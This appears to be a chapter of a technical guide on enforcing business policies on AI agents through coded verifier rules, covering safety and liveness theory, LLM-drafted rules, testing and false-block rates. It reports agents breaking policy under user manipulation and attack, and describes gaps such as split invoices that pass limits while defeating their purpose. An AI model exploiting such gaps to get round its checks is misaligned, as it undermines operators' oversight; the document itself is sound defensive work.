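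The person responsible for the documents should approve each entry on the list of people who may receive them, after confirming the address with the recipient. The entry should record which kinds of document the recipient may have, who approved it and when it expires. A contractor's entry can expire with the contract, but lists also go out of date for other reasons.

Sharing information with someone once may not justify adding them permanently to the list of approved recipients. In the deployment of FORGE as a personal assistant, an outside client asked about an unreleased product. A rule blocked the answer unless the dependency graph contained a vice-president's approval. The agent couldn't produce that approval by rewording its answer, and if the vice-president didn't reply, the answer wasn't sent.

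The agent could also add a permitted recipient without editing the list. It could add a member to a group the company has approved as a whole, change a document's label from internal to public, or mark a former contractor as active. The agent's credentials should not allow any of these changes.

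## Which requirements can and cannot be written as rules

The operations agent's three limits can become verifier rules because each forbids something that shows up in the company's records. Most written policies also contain sentences like "be polite to suppliers" and "pay every invoice on time", which a verifier can't enforce by blocking actions. A builder can sort the sentences of a policy by asking five questions in order:

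1. Is the requirement about something the verifier sees?
2. Can the verifier decide it from this delta, or does it need history?
3. Does anyone record the facts it depends on?
4. Does every term have a definition?
5. Does it forbid something, or demand that something eventually happen?

A verifier can inspect tool calls and records but not the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent "understand an invoice before paying it" cannot be written as a rule. What a verifier can inspect also depends on where it runs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe every program that an agent starts. The paper compares this verifier with three kinds of check on tool calls in 190 simulated runs of coding agents. When a harmless-looking script hid the forbidden effect, the tool-call checks almost never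 handled the case correctly, but ActPlane could still detect the effect.

**History.** To enforce the daily cap, the verifier only needs to keep a running total of the day's payments. That total must carry over between sessions, or the agent could pay $5,000 in each one. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual safeguards for agents reset after each task. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks on a single task and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 tasks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

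A rule can depend only on facts the verifier can check. "Pay for goods only after they arrive" can be a rule if the warehouse logs deliveries. If staff just tell each other what has arrived, the company has to start keeping a log or have a person decide whether to pay.

"Don't make unusually large payments to new suppliers" becomes a rule once someone defines "unusually large" as over $1,000 and "new" as first paid within the past 90 days. Without definitions, even the people who wrote a policy may apply it inconsistently. Hong and colleagues tried to work out rules from the expected answers in existing benchmarks. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse to say whether a sales lead was qualified, because answering would breach privacy. But it was supposed to answer an almost identical question in another task, so no single rule fitted both.

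**Forbidding and demanding.** A verifier can refuse a payment, but it can't make the agent propose one.

Here is the test applied to eleven sentences from the operations agent's policy:

| Policy sentence | What the test finds | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $2,000 on any one invoice | Needs earlier payments on the same invoice | Write the rule |
| Pay at most $5,000 in any one day | Needs the day's total | Write the rule |
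| Don't delete production records beyond recovery | Needs facts about production data and backups | Record the facts, then write the rule |
| Send documents only to listed recipients | Needs the list and every actual recipient | Write the rule |
| Pay for goods only after they arrive | The fact may be missing | Log deliveries, and defer until then |
| Don't make unusually large payments to new suppliers | Two terms have no definition | Define them, then write the rule |
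| Be polite to suppliers | The verifier sees the email, but "polite" has no definition that code can apply | Use a judging model |
| Understand an invoice before paying it | Concerns the agent's reasoning | Require a matching purchase order instead |
| Pay every approved invoice by its due date | Demands an action | Alert a person before the date |
| Tell finance about every payment over $1,000 | Demands an action | Have the payment tool send the notice |
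| Never reveal anything confidential to a supplier | Depends on what the agent would have written in other circumstances | Use a rule that approximates it |

The last three rows follow from results in computer science that are much older than AI agents.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as a sequence of states and a *property* as a set of runs, namely those that comply. They define two classes of property:

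- A *safety* property forbids something bad. If a run breaks it, the breach happens at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can put it right.
- A *liveness* property demands something good. However long a run has gone on without the good thing, it can still happen.

In symbols, let σᵢ be the first i steps of a run σ, let α be any unfinished run, and let β be any continuation. For a property P:

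Safety: if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

The daily cap is a safety property. Once the agent has paid out $5,140 in a day, it has broken the cap whatever it does next, since refunds don't count. Every invariant is likewise a safety property, because no later state can undo a violation. "Pay every approved invoice eventually" is a liveness property, because the agent can still pay an outstanding invoice later.

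Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They define P̄ as the smallest safety property that contains P, and L as all runs except those in P̄ but not in P. A run in both P̄ and L must therefore be in P, and they then prove that L is a liveness property.

This means a builder can split a mixed requirement. "Pay each approved invoice exactly once" combines "never pay an invoice twice", which a verifier can enforce, with "pay each approved invoice eventually", which it can't.

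### What blocking can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

1. Each run complies or fails on its own, whatever other runs the program might have had.
2. Once an unfinished run has broken the policy, no continuation makes it compliant. The monitor can't allow a temporary breach in the hope of a later repair, because the run might end before the repair.
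3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. A verifier is less drastic than Schneider's monitor because it refuses one action and lets the agent try another. But Schneider argues that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

Schneider gives the example of the policy "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", where it blocks every attempt to send. As with the rule on recipients, the builder has to identify every action that counts as sending.

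Another example is a seller who must serve any customer who has paid. After the payment, the monitor can refuse everything the seller tries except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller act.

**Deadlines.** "Pay every invoice by its due date" is technically a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid at midnight on its due date breaches the rule at an exact time and nobody can undo the breach. But the verifier can't enforce the deadline, because at midnight there is no action to block. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time. If the limit counts program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. For invoices, the company needs a scheduled job that finds unpaid ones shortly before they are due and alerts someone.

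### Holding back and inserting actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can hold back the program's actions and insert actions of its own.

Suppose finance must receive a notice of every payment over $1,000, and the notice may come after the payment. A verifier that can only allow or block actions can't enforce this as written, because the agent might stop after the payment and never send the notice. A monitor that can also delay or add actions could hold the payment until the agent proposes the notice and then release both, or it could send the notice itself.

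In general, such a monitor makes the program's actions appear to succeed but holds them back until they form a valid sequence. Database transactions and Cordon's outbox use the same idea. The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an endless run complies exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything done so far complies.

"Every advance payment must eventually lead to a delivery" is not a renewal property. If the company always makes a new advance payment before the previous delivery arrives, at least one delivery is always outstanding, even if every delivery eventually comes. A monitor that released payments only when no delivery was outstanding would hold them forever.

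As with Cordon's outbox, the agent can't get a real reply to a message that the monitor is holding back. The monitor also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

The operations agent's verifier can only allow, block or defer actions, so the payment tool should send the notice. Alternatively, the company can turn the demand into a prohibition by blocking any payment over $1,000 unless finance has already received notice of it. This works whenever the demand accompanies an action that the verifier controls. It doesn't work for "pay every approved invoice", because if the agent never pays, there is no action for the verifier to block.

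### Requirements that depend on other runs

One run doesn't contain enough information to decide whether an agent has complied with the rule "Never reveal anything confidential to a supplier." Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, "We can't accept the price increase." The message reveals nothing about the company's confidential budget if the agent would have written it whatever the budget was. But if the agent would have accepted the increase with a larger budget, the supplier has learned from the same message that money is tight.

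Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a theory of such requirements. A *hyperproperty* is a set of properties, so it applies to the whole set of runs that a system could produce. One way to express confidentiality is:

for all possible runs σ and τ: if public(σ) = public(τ), then seen(σ) = seen(τ)

Here public(σ) is the non-confidential information that goes into a run, and seen(σ) is everything the supplier observes. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the supplier must observe the same thing in both. A service-level agreement can also be a hyperproperty, for example when it limits the average response time over many runs.

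Blocking an action can't break a safety property, but it can break confidentiality. Suppose the agent emails a supplier the same price enquiry every Monday, whether or not the budget is frozen. If the verifier blocks the enquiry only when the budget is frozen, the supplier can infer the freeze from the missing email.

A monitor can therefore only approximate the requirement. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a file. Tracking what the agent has read is more precise but still blocks some harmless messages. Such rules may also let information leak, since they check the messages an agent sends and not what a supplier can infer when the agent sends nothing.

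### What predicting the delta adds

Schneider's monitor uses information only about the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take. Schneider excluded mechanisms that use information about future steps or alternative runs, and left open how much power that information would add. A verifier that predicts the delta has a little of that information, namely what the next action will lead to.

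This lets the verifier enforce rules about delayed effects and effects that the command doesn't mention, such as cascading deletions. For example, the verifier can't block tonight's purge of old records, but it can refuse a command to shorten the retention period that would cause the purge.

Prediction doesn't make liveness properties enforceable, because the verifier still can't make the agent act. Prediction also doesn't show what the agent would have written with a different budget.

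### How many requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, looking for requirements clear enough to check. They found that 61% gave the agent no such requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks stated verifiable requirements. In two of these, the requirements applied only to particular tasks. The other five were for agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools, like the operations agent.

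The researchers then went through three policies sentence by sentence and judged whether code could enforce each requirement:

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline help desk | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Assistant for medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| All three | | 93 of 126 (74%) |

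Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on a tool's arguments. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the tool can check that the ticket belongs to the user who asked. The other five, all medical, required checking the order of events or tracking information.

Hong and colleagues call the 74% a conservative lower bound, because someone else might find a way to enforce more. But language models generated the medical policy, since the original benchmark had none, and the figure might be different for a real hospital's policy. The researchers didn't implement ten of the 34 medical requirements because they lacked the expertise to supply the facts, such as which dosage units suit which medicines. An expert would have to write those facts down before code could enforce these requirements.

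Zheng, Wu and colleagues studied instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They extracted 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were policies and the rest descriptions. Seventeen percent of the policies concerned only reasoning, communication or style. The other 83% were about things a system could observe: 38% about the contents of files, 29% about a single event such as running a command, and 16% about several events, as in "run the tests before committing".

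Only 26.4% of the observable policies were self-contained, meaning that the text gave every command and path needed to write a rule. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests. The last 9.4% depended on the current task, for example on whether the user had approved a change. Only about a fifth of all the policies were both observable and self-contained. Language models assigned the labels, and people checked a sample of 100.

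The 74% and the 83% aren't comparable because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues asked whether code could enforce a requirement, while Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked whether a system could observe what a policy was about. The 83% therefore covers only the first question of the sorting test, and the 26.4% is closer to the third and fourth. A policy about the contents of a file counts as observable even though ActPlane doesn't inspect contents. The requirements studied also differ. Business rules for an agent with a few fixed tools are easier to enforce than instructions for an agent that can run any command. The operations agent is closer to the airline help desk, but its builder will still have to supply many facts that the policy leaves out.

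Even when a requirement can be written as a rule, the rule may be wrong. In the ActPlane study, an agent turned 607 policies into rules that all compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. In a separate test of 38 policies, ActPlane detected 77% of violations. Rules that were too narrow missed violations, and overly broad ones caused 17 of the 18 false blocks.

### Four kinds of requirement that resisted coding

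Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds of requirement that none of their coded checks could enforce:

- **Style.** A medical assistant must remain neutral. For the operations agent, "be polite to suppliers" is similar.
- **No invented information.** The airline agent may pass on only what the user or the tools have provided. Code can fill in a fixed message, but it can't check every claim in free text.
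- **Following a procedure.** The airline agent must ask for the user's details before asking about the trip. This order is hard to enforce, presumably because the steps take place in conversation and not in tool calls.
- **Common sense.** The airline agent may not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and someone has to interpret what counts as asking.

A judging model can check requirements that cannot be written as rules, but its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. The alternative is to replace such a requirement with a similar one that code can check.

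### Stricter and looser substitutes

For the compensation requirement, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". They call this rule weaker but more precise. It lets some breaches through, since the agent could make an unprompted offer by writing, "Reply 'compensation' if you'd like a voucher." But it is also stricter than the original requirement, because it refuses a customer who writes, "I want my money back for the delay."

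It helps to know which errors a substitute can make. Let P be the set of runs that the original requirement permits:

- A *stricter* substitute permits only runs in P. It has no missed violations but may cause false blocks.
- A *looser* substitute permits every run in P and some others. It causes no false blocks but may miss violations.

The compensation rule is neither, since it refuses some runs in P and permits some outside it.

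Any rule stricter than a safety property also enforces that property. Schneider gives the extreme case of a rule that permits nothing, which prevents every violation but also all useful work. A stricter substitute makes sense when a violation would do serious harm or be irreversible, as with payments to the wrong account. A looser one suits mistakes that someone can easily correct or that another check will probably catch.

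A company can also use both. Suppose the policy says, "Don't pay fraudulent invoices." The stricter rule might require that the invoice match a purchase order and a delivery record, and the looser one that the account not be on a list of accounts known to belong to fraudsters. The verifier then has three cases:

| Invoice | Answer |
|---|---|
| Passes both rules | Allow |
| Account is on the fraud list | Block |
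| Not on the fraud list, but has no matching order or delivery | Defer |

The "stricter" rule would still let some fraud through, because a dishonest employee could fake both the order and the delivery record. Whether a substitute rule is stricter depends on the facts it relies on as well as its wording.

### Following the rules but defeating their purpose

Suppose the company set the $2,000 limit so that a person would review larger purchases. A supplier bills a $3,800 job as two invoices of $1,900 each, and the agent pays both. Each payment is under the limit and the total is within the daily cap, but nobody has reviewed the $3,800 purchase.

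The other limits have similar gaps. If the company hasn't limited how many records the agent may archive, the agent could archive every customer record on a Monday morning. The recoverability rule allows this because someone can restore the records within four hours, but staff can't serve anyone until the records are back. The agent could also send a supplier several documents over a month that the supplier is allowed to see individually, but could combine to calculate the company's profit margin.

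An agent that does nothing follows every rule in the set but leaves the bills unpaid, and adding more prohibitions won't fix this. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can't enforce a rule that even doing nothing would break, because the monitor would have no compliant run to fall back on.

For the split invoices, the company can add up all invoices for the same job, but that closes only one gap, and only after someone has thought of it. Wu and colleagues include this problem in their model of an agent's safeguards, where whether an irreversible action is authorised depends on what the operator wants. The software has no access to that, so it uses coded checks as a substitute, such as whether the action is within the permitted scope and whether the task came from a source with authority. They call an unauthorised action that passes all these checks *contract-invisible*. The coded checks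 miss such actions by definition, so detecting them takes a judging model.

The system's limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions has two parts. Code enforces one part, which holds even if the judging model helps the attacker. The other part is inversely proportional to the model's minimum detection rate, so halving that rate doubles it.

Coded rules can still limit the damage from harmful actions they can't detect. If a fraudster gets the agent to pay invoices that pass every check, the daily cap limits the loss to $5,000 a day until someone notices. A company setting its cap should therefore consider how much it could afford to lose before anyone notices, as well as how much it normally spends.

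## Turning policy sentences into rules and testing them

Once a company knows which sentences of its policy code can enforce, someone has to write the rules. Take the sentence "The agent may pay at most $2,000 on any one invoice." It looks precise, but the builder still has to ask finance what some of the words mean:

- "Pay" covers instalments and any other tool that can send money towards the invoice.
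- "At most" means that a payment of exactly $2,000 passes.
- "$2,000" includes the bank's fees, since they also leave the account.
- "Any one invoice" means the invoice number together with the supplier, because two suppliers may both have an invoice 1047.

The builder then gives each fact a type and a source. Let *charge* be the most that the new payment can cost and *paid* be everything already paid or reserved on the invoice. Both are whole numbers of US cents, and *paid* comes from the payment ledger. The rule is:

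charge > 0 and paid + charge ≤ 200,000

The types prevent some mistakes. If a tool passes on the text "2,000 EUR", the verifier rejects it because the amount must be given as a whole number of cents.

### The rule record

The condition alone doesn't tell a colleague why the limit exists or who may change it. The builder should store that information with the rule:

| Field | Entry for the invoice limit |
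|---|---|
| Policy sentence | "The agent may pay at most $2,000 on any one invoice." |
| Purpose | A person should review larger purchases |
| Owner | Head of finance |
| Actions covered | Every tool that can pay an invoice |
| Facts used | Supplier, invoice number, largest charge, exchange rate, total paid or reserved |
| Condition | charge > 0 and paid + charge ≤ 200,000 |
| Answer if the condition fails | Block |
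| Answer if a fact is missing | Defer |
| Message to the agent | "This would bring invoice 1047 to $2,300. The limit is $2,000. Ask finance to pay it, and don't split the payment." |
| Version | 1, with the date and the name of the person who approved it |

*NOMOS* also keeps the exact policy sentence with each rule, so that an auditor can compare the two.

**Missing facts.** If nobody chooses an answer for a missing fact, the policy language chooses one. Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The invoice limit could be a permit:

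```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when {
  context.charge > 0 &&
  context.paid + context.charge <= 200000
};
```

A spending limit can be written as a permit that applies when the sum, which includes *paid*, is at most 200,000. It can also be written as a forbid that applies when the sum is over 200,000, alongside a general permit for paying invoices. The two versions give the same answers until the ledger goes down and *paid* is missing. In Cedar, a rule that hits a type error has no effect on the decision, according to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*. The permit version then allows nothing, which is safe, but the forbid version lets the payment through because the general permit still applies. Cedar's validator flags rules that may fail in this way.

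The daily cap has to go into the same permit as the other limit, because if they were in separate permits, a payment that met either one would pass. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so for the verifier to defer when facts are missing, it has to check for them before calling Cedar.

**The message.** Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, measured how the response to a violation affects the agent's work. They ran an agent on tasks in which attackers tried to get it to take harmful actions:

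| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 38.1% | 0% |
| Block only the offending tool call and return nothing | 44.6% | 0% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 62.1% | 11.9% |
| Explain and block the tool call | 63.3% | 0% |

Adding an explanation to the block raised task completion by almost 19 percentage points. With an explanation alone, the agent could still go ahead.

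### Drafting rules with a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several systems have a language model draft them. In a design Oracle describes, a model turns a policy sentence into a candidate rule, a program checks the rule's syntax, vocabulary and types, and the policy's owner approves it. The model is not used to make decisions once the rule is running.

The owner's approval matters because a wrong draft can look fine. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, list four errors that don't stop a rule from compiling:

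- The sentence forbids something, but the draft contains no rule that denies it.
- The draft drops a condition such as "for their team".
- The draft covers too many people, for example every nurse instead of the assigned nurse.
- The draft sets no default answer, so a request that matches no rule gets "undefined" instead of "no", and some programs treat that as permission.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave a model 372 access-control sentences. With a single prompt, it produced a correct rule for 15.3% of them. A pipeline that first split each sentence into parts, such as who may do what and under which conditions, raised this to 50.3%. Most of the gap was because the single prompt produced code for only 77 sentences. On those 77, it was right 74.0% of the time and the pipeline 90.9%.

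"Correct" here means that the rule compiled, met style checks and passed automatically generated tests. The pipeline built the tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so a condition lost during extraction could be missing from both. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a stricter measure, whether the draft is logically equivalent to a reference policy. Its drafts were equivalent in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

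Some drafts can't work. *NOMOS* found structural defects in 37% of 79 candidate rules for an airline help desk and 13% of 53 for a shop. The model turned the instruction to authenticate users first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, until the user was authenticated. Another draft required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Simple code can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. Six of a larger model's 91 candidates were also defective because they depended on an argument that the tool didn't have.

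VeriGuard drafts a rule as a Python function, along with formal constraints the function must meet, then improves both in three stages. First it looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. Next it generates tests and rewrites the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the constraints, and any failure goes back to the model.

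Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard by adding its stages one at a time. The first draft of the rule cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before the proof stage was added, so the benchmark couldn't show whether the proof prevented any further attacks. A judging model given the same information also stopped every attack, though agents usually completed fewer tasks under it. VeriGuard uses a language model at run time to fill in the rule's arguments, so a proven rule can still receive a wrong amount or recipient. A verifier for payments should take these values from the tool call and the ledger.

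*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) drafts new rules for every task. A model turns the user's request into a plan in which each step has a precondition, and a logic program checks every action against the plan. On 144 simulated tasks, the share with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Agents corrected 68% of the actions that the system sent back for revision.

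Finance tasks still failed 47% of the time. The paper's example shows how a condition can get lost. The user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance is above $1,000. The resulting plan requires the agent to look up the balance and the user to confirm the transfer, but no step compares the balance with $1,000. RefineAct also doesn't strictly block actions, because after three failed revisions the agent may go ahead with its last proposed action. The paper gives two different accounts of which model ran the agent, so a stronger model may explain part of the improvement.

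When limits apply to every task, as the operations agent's do, it makes more sense to draft the rules once and have their owners review them.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

Suppose the drafting model adds a zero and writes the invoice limit as 2,000,000 cents, or $20,000. The rule still compiles, contradicts nothing and always returns a result. If the model made the same mistake in VeriGuard's constraints, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the proof is only useful if a person has checked that the constraints match what the user wanted.

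A proof can relate a rule only to another formal statement, not to a policy written in ordinary language. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a correct translation requires the policy text and the rules to give the same answer in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. Evidence that the rules match the policy's meaning has to come from people who know what the policy is for, and from cases whose right answers they have agreed on.

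Two partial checks can help these people. Palumbo and colleagues check *coverage*, meaning that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule. This finds forgotten sentences but wouldn't find the extra zero. The other check translates a rule back into prose and compares it with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this second check found 26 of the 31 errors that remained after drafting. In the errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, so a human reviewer could easily miss them too.

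### Five tests, from cheapest to slowest

**Automated analysis** comes first because it needs no test cases. *SymCert* describes how it works for Cedar. A compiler turns the rules into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that disproves a claim such as "these rules deny everything". If the solver finds one, the tool converts it into a concrete request that a person can read. If none exists, the claim holds for all possible requests, which test cases can't show.

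A tool from AWS reports conditions that can never be true, permits that a forbid completely cancels, permits that another permit makes redundant, and kinds of action that the rules always deny. Suppose someone copies in a rule meant for an agent that handles only large invoices, and it forbids payments under $2,500. Combined with the $2,000 limit, it blocks every payment, and the tool would report this. Cedar's compiler can also prove that a rule never fails with an error, or that two sets of rules always give the same answers. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), similar checks run while the model drafts its rules, and the model revises them in response.

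This kind of analysis checks one request at a time, so it can miss a deadlock that involves several actions. If finance must receive notice before any payment over $1,000 but isn't on the list of approved recipients, the agent can never make such a payment. *NOMOS* has the same limitation, since two rules can each pass its checks and still block each other.

**Paired cases** test what a rule means. Each pair differs in one fact, and that fact should change the answer. The owner should agree on the answers before seeing the code. For the invoice limit, the pairs might be:

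| Fact that changes | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2,000.00: allow | $2,000.01: block |
| Currency | 1,900 US dollars: allow | 1,900 Kuwaiti dinars: block |
| Which of the supplier's invoices received $1,800 this morning | $1,800 now, earlier payment on another invoice: allow | $1,800 now, earlier payment on this invoice: block |
| Status of an earlier $900 payment on this invoice | $1,200 now, bank rejected the $900: allow | $1,200 now, the $900 is pending: block |
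| Ledger | $1,800, ledger available: allow | $1,800, ledger unavailable: defer |

The first pair would expose the extra zero, because the faulty rule would allow $2,000.01.

To check the tests themselves, the builder puts a small, deliberate fault in the rule and runs the cases again. If every case still passes, the tests have a gap. Programmers call this mutation testing, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends it for agent policies, along with scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules.

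| Fault put into the rule | Case that now gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| "Less than" instead of "at most" | $2,000.00 |
| Adds up payments by supplier, not by invoice | $1,800 after a payment on another invoice |
| Ignores pending payments | $1,200 while $900 is pending |
| Counts only today's payments on the invoice | None |

The last fault goes unnoticed because every earlier payment in the test cases could have been made today. The builder should add a case in which $1,800 was paid last week and another $1,800 is proposed now. The verifier should block the new payment.

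**Replay** runs the rules over past actions. It can find problems that nobody thought to test, since real invoices include odd currencies, credit notes and suppliers with two names. *NOMOS* replayed rules over recordings of agents that had worked without them. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model mistakenly drafted the opposite rule, which forbade payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. The rule passed the structural checks, but in replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests from successful runs. The same condition also applied to the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The builder should therefore check the results for each combination of rule and tool, and remove only the faulty combinations.

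For the operations agent, the company could run last year's payments through the verifier, including those that employees made. The replay has to use the facts as they stood on the day of each payment, or the verifier will refuse payments to suppliers that have since left the list. Some refusals may be correct, because employees sometimes break the policy. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, because the records only show what happened after the payment went through.

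**Observation mode** comes last. The verifier applies the new rule to the agent's real actions and records its decisions without enforcing them. This also tests the live connections to the ledger and the supplier list, which a replay may not use. Until the company enforces the rule, it needs another safeguard, such as an employee who approves each payment. Someone then has to review the recorded blocks and decide which were correct. It also helps to check a sample of the allowed actions, because any violations the rule missed will be among them.

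### Why a 1% false-block rate is too high

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which break the policy, and the verifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions. It blocks 9 violations and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate actions. Although both rates sound good, about one block in twelve is correct.

Catching more violations would hardly change this. If the verifier caught all 10, about 9% of its blocks would be correct instead of 8%. The false-block rate matters far more:

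| False-block rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

For at least half of the blocks to be correct, false blocks can't outnumber the violations the verifier catches. Here it catches 9 in 10,000 actions, so the false-block rate can't exceed about 0.09%. Even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its judging model would produce about 40 false blocks in 10,000 actions. The limit applies to all the rules combined, and ten rules that each wrongly block 0.1% of actions could together block up to 1%.

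Coded rules have an advantage here because their false blocks follow a pattern. If a rule misreads yen as dollars, it will refuse almost every large yen invoice, and one correction fixes all of those false blocks. A judging model's errors are often harder to trace to a single cause.

If a rule causes no false blocks in *n* legitimate actions, its true false-block rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 legitimate actions without a false block. An agent that pays 20 invoices a day would need 150 days to reach that number, so it makes sense to replay old payments first. The calculation assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones.

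The acceptable number of false blocks depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Delaying a hundred supplier payments may be acceptable if it stops nine payments to fraudsters, but probably not if it stops nine payments that were a few dollars over the limit.

### Coded rules and task completion

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the common objection that rules make agents less useful. They used the three benchmarks they had searched for enforceable requirements, with 50 airline tasks, 100 tasks for a voice assistant in a car and 300 tasks with medical records. A language model simulated the user. They compared the agent's work with and without coded rules, and the agent had the full policy in its prompt in both cases.

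To count violations in runs without rules, the researchers ran the same checks in observation mode. When a check needed information that the original tools didn't ask for, such as the user's ID, they paused the run and asked the agent for it. They then returned the run to the point where they had paused it, so that the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, without coded rules | Task success without coded rules | Task success with coded rules |
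|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

In another 50 medical tasks, the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. Violations rose to 62%, and to 78% when the agent made general-purpose web requests instead of using a separate tool for each job.

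There were no violations with coded rules, but this was guaranteed because the same checks did the blocking and the counting. The result therefore doesn't show whether the rules matched the policy. Task success is a more informative measure. It never fell, though only the gains for the car assistant and the medical records were statistically significant. The medical gain was smaller and no longer significant when measured against the agent that used general-purpose web requests, which completed 64% of its tasks. Newer models would probably break fewer rules, since GPT-5 broke far fewer than GPT-4o.

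The explanations sent with each block probably account for part of the gain. The scoring also contributes, because the airline benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the right state. A forbidden cancellation therefore counts as a failed task, as it would for a company that cares about its policy, and preventing it can only help the score.

*NOMOS* measured violations against separately written reference rules, so the test could expose errors in its own rules. With its rules in place, the share of changes that broke the policy on airline tasks fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The rules mostly left legitimate changes alone. The number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113 on airline tasks, and it rose from 423 to 542 on shop tasks.

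Some rules that stop attacks also block legitimate work. In a set of workplace chat tasks, *NOMOS* first used a rule that never fired because it checked an argument the tool didn't have, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. A corrected version, which allowed only targets the user had named, stopped all 15, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many tasks required the agent to find the right person or channel by reading messages, and the rule couldn't distinguish this from following an attacker's instructions.

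The effect of the rules also varies by model. In the VeriGuard tests, the rules raised the share of tasks that agents under attack completed from 42.1% to 63.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it slightly on Claude Sonnet 4, from 89.0% to 85.1%.

The spending limits should interfere little with the operations agent's work, because they depend on amounts and totals, not on how the agent found the invoice. The recipient rule is more likely to interfere. If it accepted only accounts that the user had typed in, the agent could pay almost none of the invoices it found in the inbox, which is another reason to take the account from the supplier's record.

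## How rules go out of date and how to maintain them

Testing shows how a rule behaves with the facts, tools and agent of that day. All of these change later, so a rule that nobody has edited can start giving wrong answers. There are five common causes:

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The facts change | A supplier moves to another bank, or an employee leaves | Returned payments, repeated blocks for one supplier, or differences between the verifier's list and the source system |
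| A tool changes | The email tool gains a "bcc" field | The tool's description differs from the stored copy, or its real effects differ from the predicted delta |
| The policy changes | Finance lowers the invoice limit to $1,500 | The sentence stored with the rule no longer matches the policy document |
| The agent changes | The company switches to a new model | A rule's block rate jumps or drops on the day of the switch |
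| Exceptions pile up | A contractor admitted for one project is still on the list two years later | Exceptions that have no expiry date or that nobody has used for months |

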